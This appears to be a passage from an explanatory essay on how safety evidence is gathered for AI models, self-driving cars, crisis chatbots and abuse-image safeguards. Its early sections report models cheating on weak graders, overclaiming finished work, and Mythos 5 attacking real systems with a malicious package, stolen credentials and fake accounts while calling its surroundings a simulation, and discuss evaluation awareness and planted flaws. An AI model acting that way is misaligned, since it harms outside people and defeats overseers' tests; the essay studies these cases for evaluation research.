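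Peralice calls this very tentative, since it was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, but other results from the same work are consistent with it. Across a wider benchmark of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, the benchmark made the newer model look much more honest than it is.

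### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several tests turned out to involve real people and companies, which nobody could have arranged ethically. Anthropic described four such incidents in September. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's computers. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but the test partner had left the connection open by mistake.

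In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently run by security companies that scan new packages, and the model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a real database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its targets were real, but this may have been luck, because it carried on in most replays.

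Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and in July Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. Anthropic later decided that it should not have inferred the model's beliefs from the model's statements. When the company showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its steps.

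Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as without those signs. When one line stated unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, it never used that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

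AISI's incident came from tests in July in which, AISI's *Incident Report* explains, the institute deliberately gave models internet access and turned off some safety filters to find out what they could do. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

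Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped the run just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, while another program simulated the responses to its actions, or asked the model about the situation.

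After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm.

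The two investigations seem to reach different conclusions about whether telling Mythos 5 the truth makes it stop, which may be due to where the message was placed. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. AISI put its information in a summary of earlier work, where it may have had less influence. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because nobody has tried both kinds of message on both incidents.

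### From the incidents to ordinary use

People often worry that models will behave better under test than in use, but Mythos 5 treated the idea that it was in a simulation as permission to behave badly, and kept to that idea when the evidence was against it. A model's claim that a test isn't real is therefore no reason for a developer to dismiss bad conduct in that test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such conduct as important evidence, and the incidents justify this because the same excuse accompanied attacks on real systems.

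The replays also show that asking a model what would be harmful is a poor substitute for watching what it does in the middle of a long task. Evaluators who only asked questions would have found that Mythos 5 understood the situation.

Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and could not be solved within its permitted scope, and this omission is the simplest explanation for the lack of warning. The lack of warning doesn't prove that Mythos 5 recognised the checks and behaved well because it was being tested. Anthropic has since added a similar exercise and expects that other gaps remain.

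The incidents also don't give a rate for ordinary use. Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%, but those runs were all from one set of hacking exercises with safeguards off. Anthropic found only four incidents in a search of some 481 million transcripts, but dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because the first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million. The company thinks such conduct is unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack anything. That is a reasonable prediction, but the investigation didn't sample that condition.

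It is even harder to tell whether newer models are better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from Opus 5.5, but thought this might be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too readily for them to trust the results.

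### Measuring the gap directly

Some misconduct happens often enough in real use to be counted. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they could sample transcripts of models at work and track evaluation awareness across stages of training. Tracking matters because training can change this awareness a great deal. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

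Evaluators could begin by comparing how often a model commits a minor fault in real use and in tests, such as claiming to have finished work that is incomplete. If it does this in 10% of real tasks and 5% of test tasks, about 435 transcripts from each setting would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks would have to be similar, or the difference might arise only because real work is harder. Evaluators could also copy tasks from real use into the test and run them with and without telling the model that it is being tested.

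Researchers with access to a model's internals can also suppress or strengthen the signals associated with recognising a test. Several studies that Li and colleagues cite find that this changes behaviour relevant to safety. Such an intervention would give the estimate of direction and size that cheema asks for, if it doesn't also change something else.

None of this would measure how a model behaves in situations that have not yet occurred. If a model made exaggerated claims about as often under test as in use, it would be more believable that its rate of sabotage was also similar in both, but a model may have much more reason to be careful about sabotage.

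### What audits of the evidence have found

A model recognising that it is being tested is only one threat to the validity of safety evaluations. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that might let a model escape human control, such as deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would generalise to real use. No study received a high rating for generalising.

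Overall, they judge loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. They found convergent evidence from two studies for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score it, but no confirmation that it emerges under natural conditions. They also suspect that responsible researchers may never achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties.

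The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and parts of it are out of date. It rates situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". That rating is hard to defend for models that suspect they are being tested in nearly every case. The 2026 incidents have some of the realism that the 19 studies lacked. But they are evidence of recklessness rather than of a bid for power, because Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had goals beyond its task or tried to evade oversight.

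A safety score can also mislead for reasons that have nothing to do with realism. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks of agent safety. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision and recall, which are other names for positive predictive value and sensitivity:

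F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that are unsafe, here 52.7%. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The same 18 models ranked quite differently on three of the benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks to carry out, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, regardless of whether it refused. A model that tries to do harm and fails can therefore look safe, so the score partly reflects the model's ability as well as its tendency to do harm.

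Small samples were also misleading. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64, but among all 18 the correlation was 0.02. The benchmarks measure different things, so disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid, but a developer who reports one score as a model's safety overclaims.

### Models with planted flaws

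Flaws that arise by accident are too rare and uncontrolled to study in detail, so researchers create them on purpose, as they did with the sandbagging models in the auditing game. They call a model given a flaw this way a model organism. It is AI's closest equivalent to an animal bred to have a disease.

Researchers usually start with an open model, write examples of the flaw they want, train the model on them, and check that it shows the flaw where it should and not elsewhere. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained a model to be sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users, on harmless-looking arithmetic. In every training example, the user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The researchers then gave the model wrong answers to see whether it would confirm those too.

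One study tested consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related questions, on 108 organisms, made from seven open models and covering four kinds of flaw. The training generally reduced reward hacking. It also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in many other situations. But it made sycophancy worse. A developer who had tried the method only on reward hackers would have thought it safe, just as a drug developer can be misled by testing in a single species.

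A model organism can prove that a flaw is possible and that a given method can find or remove it in at least one case, but not how often the flaw arises naturally. If researchers train 100 models to have a flaw and 95 acquire it, the 95% measures how well the training works. Africa and Mani left out attempts that failed to produce the flaw, which is sensible when studying a treatment but would invalidate an estimate of frequency.

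Success at detecting planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones either. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden flaw, and uses a detector that catches 90% of planted flaws and raises false alarms on 5% of sound models. If the detector works equally well on natural flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 20% of natural flaws, the chance is still almost 9%.

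Companies already use related evidence in their safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" as evidence that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "somewhat unlikely". Together with other arguments, the company concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely", but it lists among the limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

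### How the training recipe changes the result

Mice can have the symptoms of a disease without the disease, and AI models with deliberately planted flaws, called model organisms, have a similar weakness. Two models may show a flaw equally often but differ in ways that make it easier or harder for researchers to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, compared two models that both showed the planted behaviour 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself.

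They also made new versions of 80 published organisms with hidden decision rules. The originals had learned by copying example answers, while the new versions learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The originals had kept only 86% of the starting model's score for conversation and 47% of its score for natural reasoning, and the new versions recovered much of the loss. The organisms whose general abilities improved most also tended to have hidden rules that became easier to recover with the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words.

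A second set of 19 organisms gave a similar result. The better an organism had kept its general knowledge, the more of its planted flaw the logit lens revealed, with a correlation of 0.76. All 19 came from one small model and each had one of three planted flaws, so they are not 19 independent cases. Still, a researcher who tested the logit lens only on damaged organisms could have wrongly concluded that it doesn't work.

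Narrow training can also make a detector seem more effective than it is, because it sometimes leaves traces of the planted subject throughout a model's internal activity, even when the model is processing unrelated text. A detector that picks up those traces may find nothing in a model whose flaw developed during ordinary training.

Wang, Bau and Wallace therefore propose measuring how natural an organism is. One measure asks a judge to tell the organism's reasoning on mathematics problems from that of the original model, with 50% accuracy meaning that the judge can't. Another compares the two models' internal activity on 10,000 unrelated passages, translates the difference into words, and counts how many of the words give the planted flaw away. To make an organism more natural, they blend its weights with those of the original:

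*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*<sub>original</sub> + *q* *W*<sub>flawed</sub>

With *q* at 1, the organism keeps the full flaw and all the side effects of training. Lowering *q* moves it back towards the original model and weakens both.

These measures would catch a badly made model organism, and they deserve wide use. But "natural" here means similar to the original model, not to a model that acquired the flaw by itself. Long training that makes a model reckless might also change its reasoning and internal activity a great deal, and the model would then score as unnatural.

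### What would settle the worth of organisms

The best argument for using model organisms is that researchers know what is wrong with them. Africa and Mani point out that when misalignment arises naturally, the truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control. With a model organism, researchers can count how often a detector misses the flaw and compare the organism with an otherwise identical model that lacks the flaw.

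This defence is convincing for early work on detectors, as long as the organisms are well made. A method that can't find a planted flaw in an undamaged model is unlikely to find a subtler one. Finding the planted flaw is weaker evidence that the method works, because planted flaws may be easier to find.

Flaws that developers discovered after release could show how much weaker detection methods are on flaws that nobody planted. Mythos 5, for example, tends to interpret evidence in favour of continuing its task. Nobody seems to have planted this tendency on purpose, since Anthropic searched the model's training data and found no single cause. Researchers could plant the same tendency in an older model in several ways and rank, say, 20 detection methods by how well they find it. Other researchers, who don't know which model is which, could then try the same methods on Mythos 5 and on the later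 models that show the tendency least.

If the methods that do best on the organisms also do best on Mythos 5, that would be real evidence for using organisms. With 20 methods, the correlation between the two rankings would have to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, and the result would apply to only one flaw. A convincing test would need perhaps a dozen naturally arising flaws, so several companies would probably have to share access to older models and records of what went wrong with them.

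The same experiment would test the measures of naturalness. If organisms with higher naturalness scores predict the results on Mythos 5 better than the others, developers should require high scores before relying on an organism. If they predict no better, researchers will need to compare organisms with naturally flawed models rather than with the sound models the organisms were made from.

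## Whether simulation can replace data that nobody may collect

A simulation tests the real system in an imitated situation, whereas a model organism imitates a flawed system. The situation might be a pedestrian stepping into the road or a person in despair typing to a chatbot. The result is more trustworthy when more of the imitation comes from observation and less from its makers' assumptions.

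### How many miles safety would take

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to be driven to show that they are safe by counting crashes. They would need to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and for some comparisons hundreds of billions, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

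The lower figures come from the zero-failure bound, using a human rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles. Showing a modest improvement takes much longer, because it requires enough deaths to compare. If a car killed 0.8 people per 100 million miles instead of one, it would have to drive about 14 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, and it would kill about 115 people over that distance.

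Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes of every kind instead of only fatal ones. He read Kalra and Paddock's graph as showing that a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover by driving 10,000 miles each. Seat belts and airbags would still prevent deaths in most crashes. This method works only if a crash is about as likely to be deadly when a computer drives as when a person does, which nobody could know in 2016.

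### Replaying fatal crashes

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In computer simulations of these crashes, they replaced a human driver with the driving system of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. If a crash involved two vehicles, they simulated it once with the system as the driver who started the conflict and once with it as the driver who had to respond. Safe Car News' *Waymo simulates how autonomous cars prevent fatal collisions* reports 91 simulations, 52 of them with the system as the driver who started the conflict.

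The system avoided every crash when it took the initiator's role and 82% of crashes when it took the responder's. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that it reduced the severity of the rest, except those in which another vehicle struck it from behind.

The physics is the most reliable part of such a simulation. A car travelling at speed *v* stops in a distance of about

*vt* + *v*² / (2*μg*)

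where *t* is the reaction time, *μ* the friction between tyres and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) with a friction of 0.7, braking takes 29 metres. A driver who reacts in half a second stops within 39 metres, and one who takes a second and a half needs 59. If a pedestrian is 45 metres ahead, the quicker driver stops in time and the slower one hits the pedestrian at about 14 metres per second. Engineers can measure every quantity in this calculation without hurting anyone.

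The behaviour of other people is less certain. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the human did, the driver behind or the pedestrian ahead might also have acted differently, and no crash record shows how. Scanlon and colleagues also sampled only crashes that human drivers had been in. Replaying those crashes can show whether a computer avoids human mistakes, but not whether it makes new ones, such as stopping where no person would.

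The perfect score as initiator is also less impressive than it sounds, because many fatal crashes begin with a drunk, distracted or speeding driver, and replacing that driver with any sober, law-abiding one would prevent many of them. For the responder's role, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding comparison, a model of an unimpaired human who is watching the danger. In 16 simulated conflicts, the human model removed 84% of the risk of serious injury and Waymo's system removed 93%. Most of the benefit therefore came from paying attention, though Waymo's system left less than half as much risk as the human model did.

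### What 271 million miles can check

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences.

| Outcome of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
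| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Death alone | not reported | not reported | too few miles to judge |

The company has an interest in these figures, but they rest on crash reports that US regulators require, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis. The injury comparison corrects for the 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large.

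Only three of the most serious crashes occurred, so chance could have affected that result, but chance alone can't explain it. The 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%.

There is therefore now enough road data to assess injuries, including serious ones, but not deaths. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused two or three deaths over the same distance. A fleet with no deaths over that distance could still have a true rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly worse than the human rate.

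As with aircraft software, what we can conclude from a record of deaths depends partly on how confident we were beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply to Kalra and Paddock on an engineers' mailing list, points out that every developer takes precautions that support some confidence in a car before it drives anywhere. Suppose a fleet covers 271 million miles without a death, and it must be either as deadly as human drivers or five times safer. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that it was safer should now be almost 99% sure, while someone who was 10% sure should now be 49% sure. Simulation is one of the few ways to gain confidence before a fleet has driven that far.

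The later road data also give some support to the 2021 simulations, which had suggested that the system could do little about being struck from behind. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%. Front-to-rear collisions now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published figures don't separate the cases in which the Waymo was in front, so this is a partial check.

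Bishop's shortcut was too pessimistic, since serious injuries fell more than injuries overall. That is reassuring for Waymo, but it also shows that minor and severe crashes need not fall in proportion. With a different system, serious injuries might fall less than injuries overall.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little, and covers only cities without appreciable snow. It also combines many versions of the software. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and a fleet that was no safer would have had none about 15% of the time.

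If Waymo's true death rate is a fifth of the human one, about 630 million miles would probably be enough to show that it is lower. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could drive that far within a few years. A better test of the simulator would be to publish its predictions for freeways or snow, by type of crash, before the cars drive in those conditions in large numbers. If the predictions proved accurate, regulators could give more weight to the simulator's results on deaths.

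### Chatbots and people in crisis

If a chatbot has many users, some will be thinking of suicide. Researchers cannot ethically cause such a crisis to see how the chatbot responds, or assign people already in crisis to a chatbot that might make things worse.

Testers can simulate the user instead. Clinicians write profiles that describe a person's circumstances, how openly they talk about suicide, and how they react to offers of help. A second language model plays the person over many turns, and clinicians grade the transcript. They might check whether the chatbot noticed the danger, asked about it directly, withheld anything that would make an attempt easier, and helped the person reach someone who could help. Medical schools examine students in a similar way, with actors as patients. A test of single messages would miss a chatbot that responds well at first but gives in when the user keeps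 pressing.

No equation describes how a person in despair will react to a sentence, so the test assumes that simulated people talk like real people and that a better grade means less harm.

The mix of simulated users can matter as much as their realism. Suppose a chatbot responds badly to 1% of users who state their intentions openly and to 20% of those who only hint. If 90% of the simulated users are open, testers will see a failure rate of 2.9%. If only 30% of real users are open, the failure rate in use will be 14.3%, about five times as high. Testers could easily correct the result if they knew the real mix, but they can learn it only from real conversations.

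Expert grading also needs checking. Suppose two clinicians each find 80% of responses acceptable. If they graded at random in those proportions, they would agree 68% of the time. Actual agreement of 80% is therefore only three-eighths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Developers should report this chance-corrected figure before they use the grades to train an automatic grader. Otherwise, the grader will be trained to treat one clinician's opinion as the truth.

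A company that runs a chatbot can partly check whether simulated conversations match real ones, because it has records of real use. It could have clinicians review a mix of real and simulated transcripts without telling them which is which, then compare how often the chatbot fails in each. The chatbot may detect the difference even if the clinicians don't, since models can often distinguish a test from real use.

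Replaying a real conversation with a new chatbot is harder than reconstructing a car crash. The person's later messages answered what the old chatbot wrote, so they may make no sense after a different reply. The other driver in a crash might also have reacted differently, but a driver can swerve or brake in only a few ways, far fewer than the replies a person could give a chatbot.

Privacy limits who can do this work. Removing names may not hide someone who has described a family, a job and a recent loss, so sharing the records with outside researchers could expose people in crisis. Someone in that state is also poorly placed to consent. The transcript also ends when the person stops typing, so even if it contains a kind reply and a thank-you, it doesn't show whether the person was safe the next morning.

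A convincing study would ask people for consent while they are well. Those who agreed would let researchers read any later crisis conversation and contact them afterwards, and clinicians would need to be ready to intervene. Suicide attempts would probably be too rare to serve as the main outcome. If one participant in 1,000 made an attempt in the month after such a conversation, the study would need about 47,000 people per group to detect a halving of that rate. Researchers could instead measure people's distress a few days later and whether they had reached human help. If chatbots that scored better in simulation also did better on those measures, developers could rely on the simulation much more. Some doubt would remain, because volunteers may differ from other users and the people who never reply to the follow-up may be the ones who came to harm.

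### Images that are illegal to make

Simulated crashes and simulated users put nobody's life at risk, but making an artificial image of child sexual abuse is itself a crime. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that British law covers such images however people make them, even when the child is wholly invented. Many also use the likeness of a real child. Developers therefore cannot replace the forbidden data with synthetic examples.

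Nor could they identify when safeguards had failed or verify that a repair had helped, as the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges.

Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister confirmed that Parliament must approve the regulations and promised strict safeguards. After that approval, ministers can choose the testers and set their conditions without another vote. Developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation are eligible, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Testers who break the conditions could face a fine.

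The Act also creates an offence of possessing, adapting or supplying a model optimised to make such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Applying worst-case fine-tuning, the method OpenAI used on gpt-oss, to an image generator could therefore produce a model that is illegal to possess. The new offence is among those that regulations may cover, and according to the government's factsheet on the Act, ministers could permit organisations to possess such models to test what they can do.

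Until testing is authorised, developers have to rely on what AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods". They can disconnect the image generator and run only the filter that screens requests, but this doesn't test the model behind it. They can also try to remove an ingredient of the illegal images from the training data and test whether the model can still produce that ingredient. Removing only the illegal images wouldn't show that the model is unable to produce them, because a model can combine things it has seen separately.

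Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested a proposal to remove all pictures of children from training data. As a harmless stand-in for the illegal content, they chose a child wearing glasses, partly because glasses can make it harder to recognise that the person shown is a child. They trained image models from scratch on public photograph collections, with and without the filter, and asked people to judge whether the results showed a child wearing glasses.

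The filter could not find every picture of a child. The best of more than 20 detection methods caught 94% of the images of children in one collection, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children. In a collection of two billion images, 7% of which show children, a method with the same detection rate would miss about eight million images of children.

Creţu and colleagues measured protection by estimating how many attempts a user needs to succeed. A defence that cuts the chance of success per attempt from 50% to 25% raises the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success only from 5 to 11. In the experiment, filtering added only a few attempts to the number needed to produce the stand-in. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers, and none when it publishes the weights. Filtering also damaged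 harmless uses, such as generating pictures of playgrounds.

This is good evidence against relying on the filter. A defence that fails to keep a model from combining two ordinary things probably won't keep it from combining two others. The experiment probably also understated the weakness of filters at full scale, because filtering a larger collection leaves more pictures of children in it. But the stand-in can't show how many attempts it would take to produce the illegal images, and a defence that stopped the stand-in might still fail to stop them.

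Authorised testing could settle this without becoming routine. Testers could rank 12 models with different safeguards using the harmless stand-in, then rank them again using a small number of direct tests under strict controls. A correlation above about 0.59 between the two rankings would be unlikely to arise by chance, and developers could then use the stand-in for most of their work. If the rankings disagreed, developers would need a better stand-in. The direct tests would still create harmful images, so testers should run only as many as the comparison requires. AISI plans to help design rules that prevent leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

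A British defence would not protect a company from prosecution elsewhere. Testing under that defence also can't show what people do with a model after downloading it, and AISI warns that checks before release cannot fully prevent them from misusing it.

### When a simulation deserves trust

Driving has the best simulations of the three because its physics is known, its inputs come from real crashes, and injuries on the road later provided a check. That check is probably the most valuable part, since it can expose errors in the physics and the inputs. It is more useful when the prediction comes first, as when researchers used a mathematical model to warn about late treatment with tecovirimat before the mpox trials reported. As with animal studies, the quantity that researchers check must also predict the harm that matters, so a realistic transcript is not enough to show that a person is safe.

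Critics object that a simulator reflects only what its makers already believe. Suppose it leaves out 1% of the dangerous situations a system will meet, and the system fails in every omitted one. A million simulated trials without a failure would appear to put the failure rate below three in a million, while the true rate would be 10,000 in a million. More trials would make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate. If the same engineers built the system and the simulator, they may well have overlooked the same situations in both.

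Defenders can reply that a simulator's assumptions are at least written down, so outsiders can change them one at a time and see whether the conclusion still holds. If the friction in the stopping example is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the car needs five more metres to brake. The quicker driver still stops in time, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Real inputs also include events that the simulator's makers did not choose, such as the crashes Waymo used from Chandler between 2008 and 2017.

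This reply is convincing for assumptions that somebody has listed, but it doesn't address situations nobody thought of. Developers can estimate how common those are by comparing real incidents with what the simulator already contained. Waymo could count how many of its roughly 183 injury crashes were unlike anything in its simulator beforehand. If there were none, the share of injury crashes missing from the simulator would probably be below 1.6%. A chatbot company could do the same with crisis conversations that users had agreed to share. The count would be much less informative for abuse images, because people misuse downloaded models in private and investigators see only the cases that come to light.
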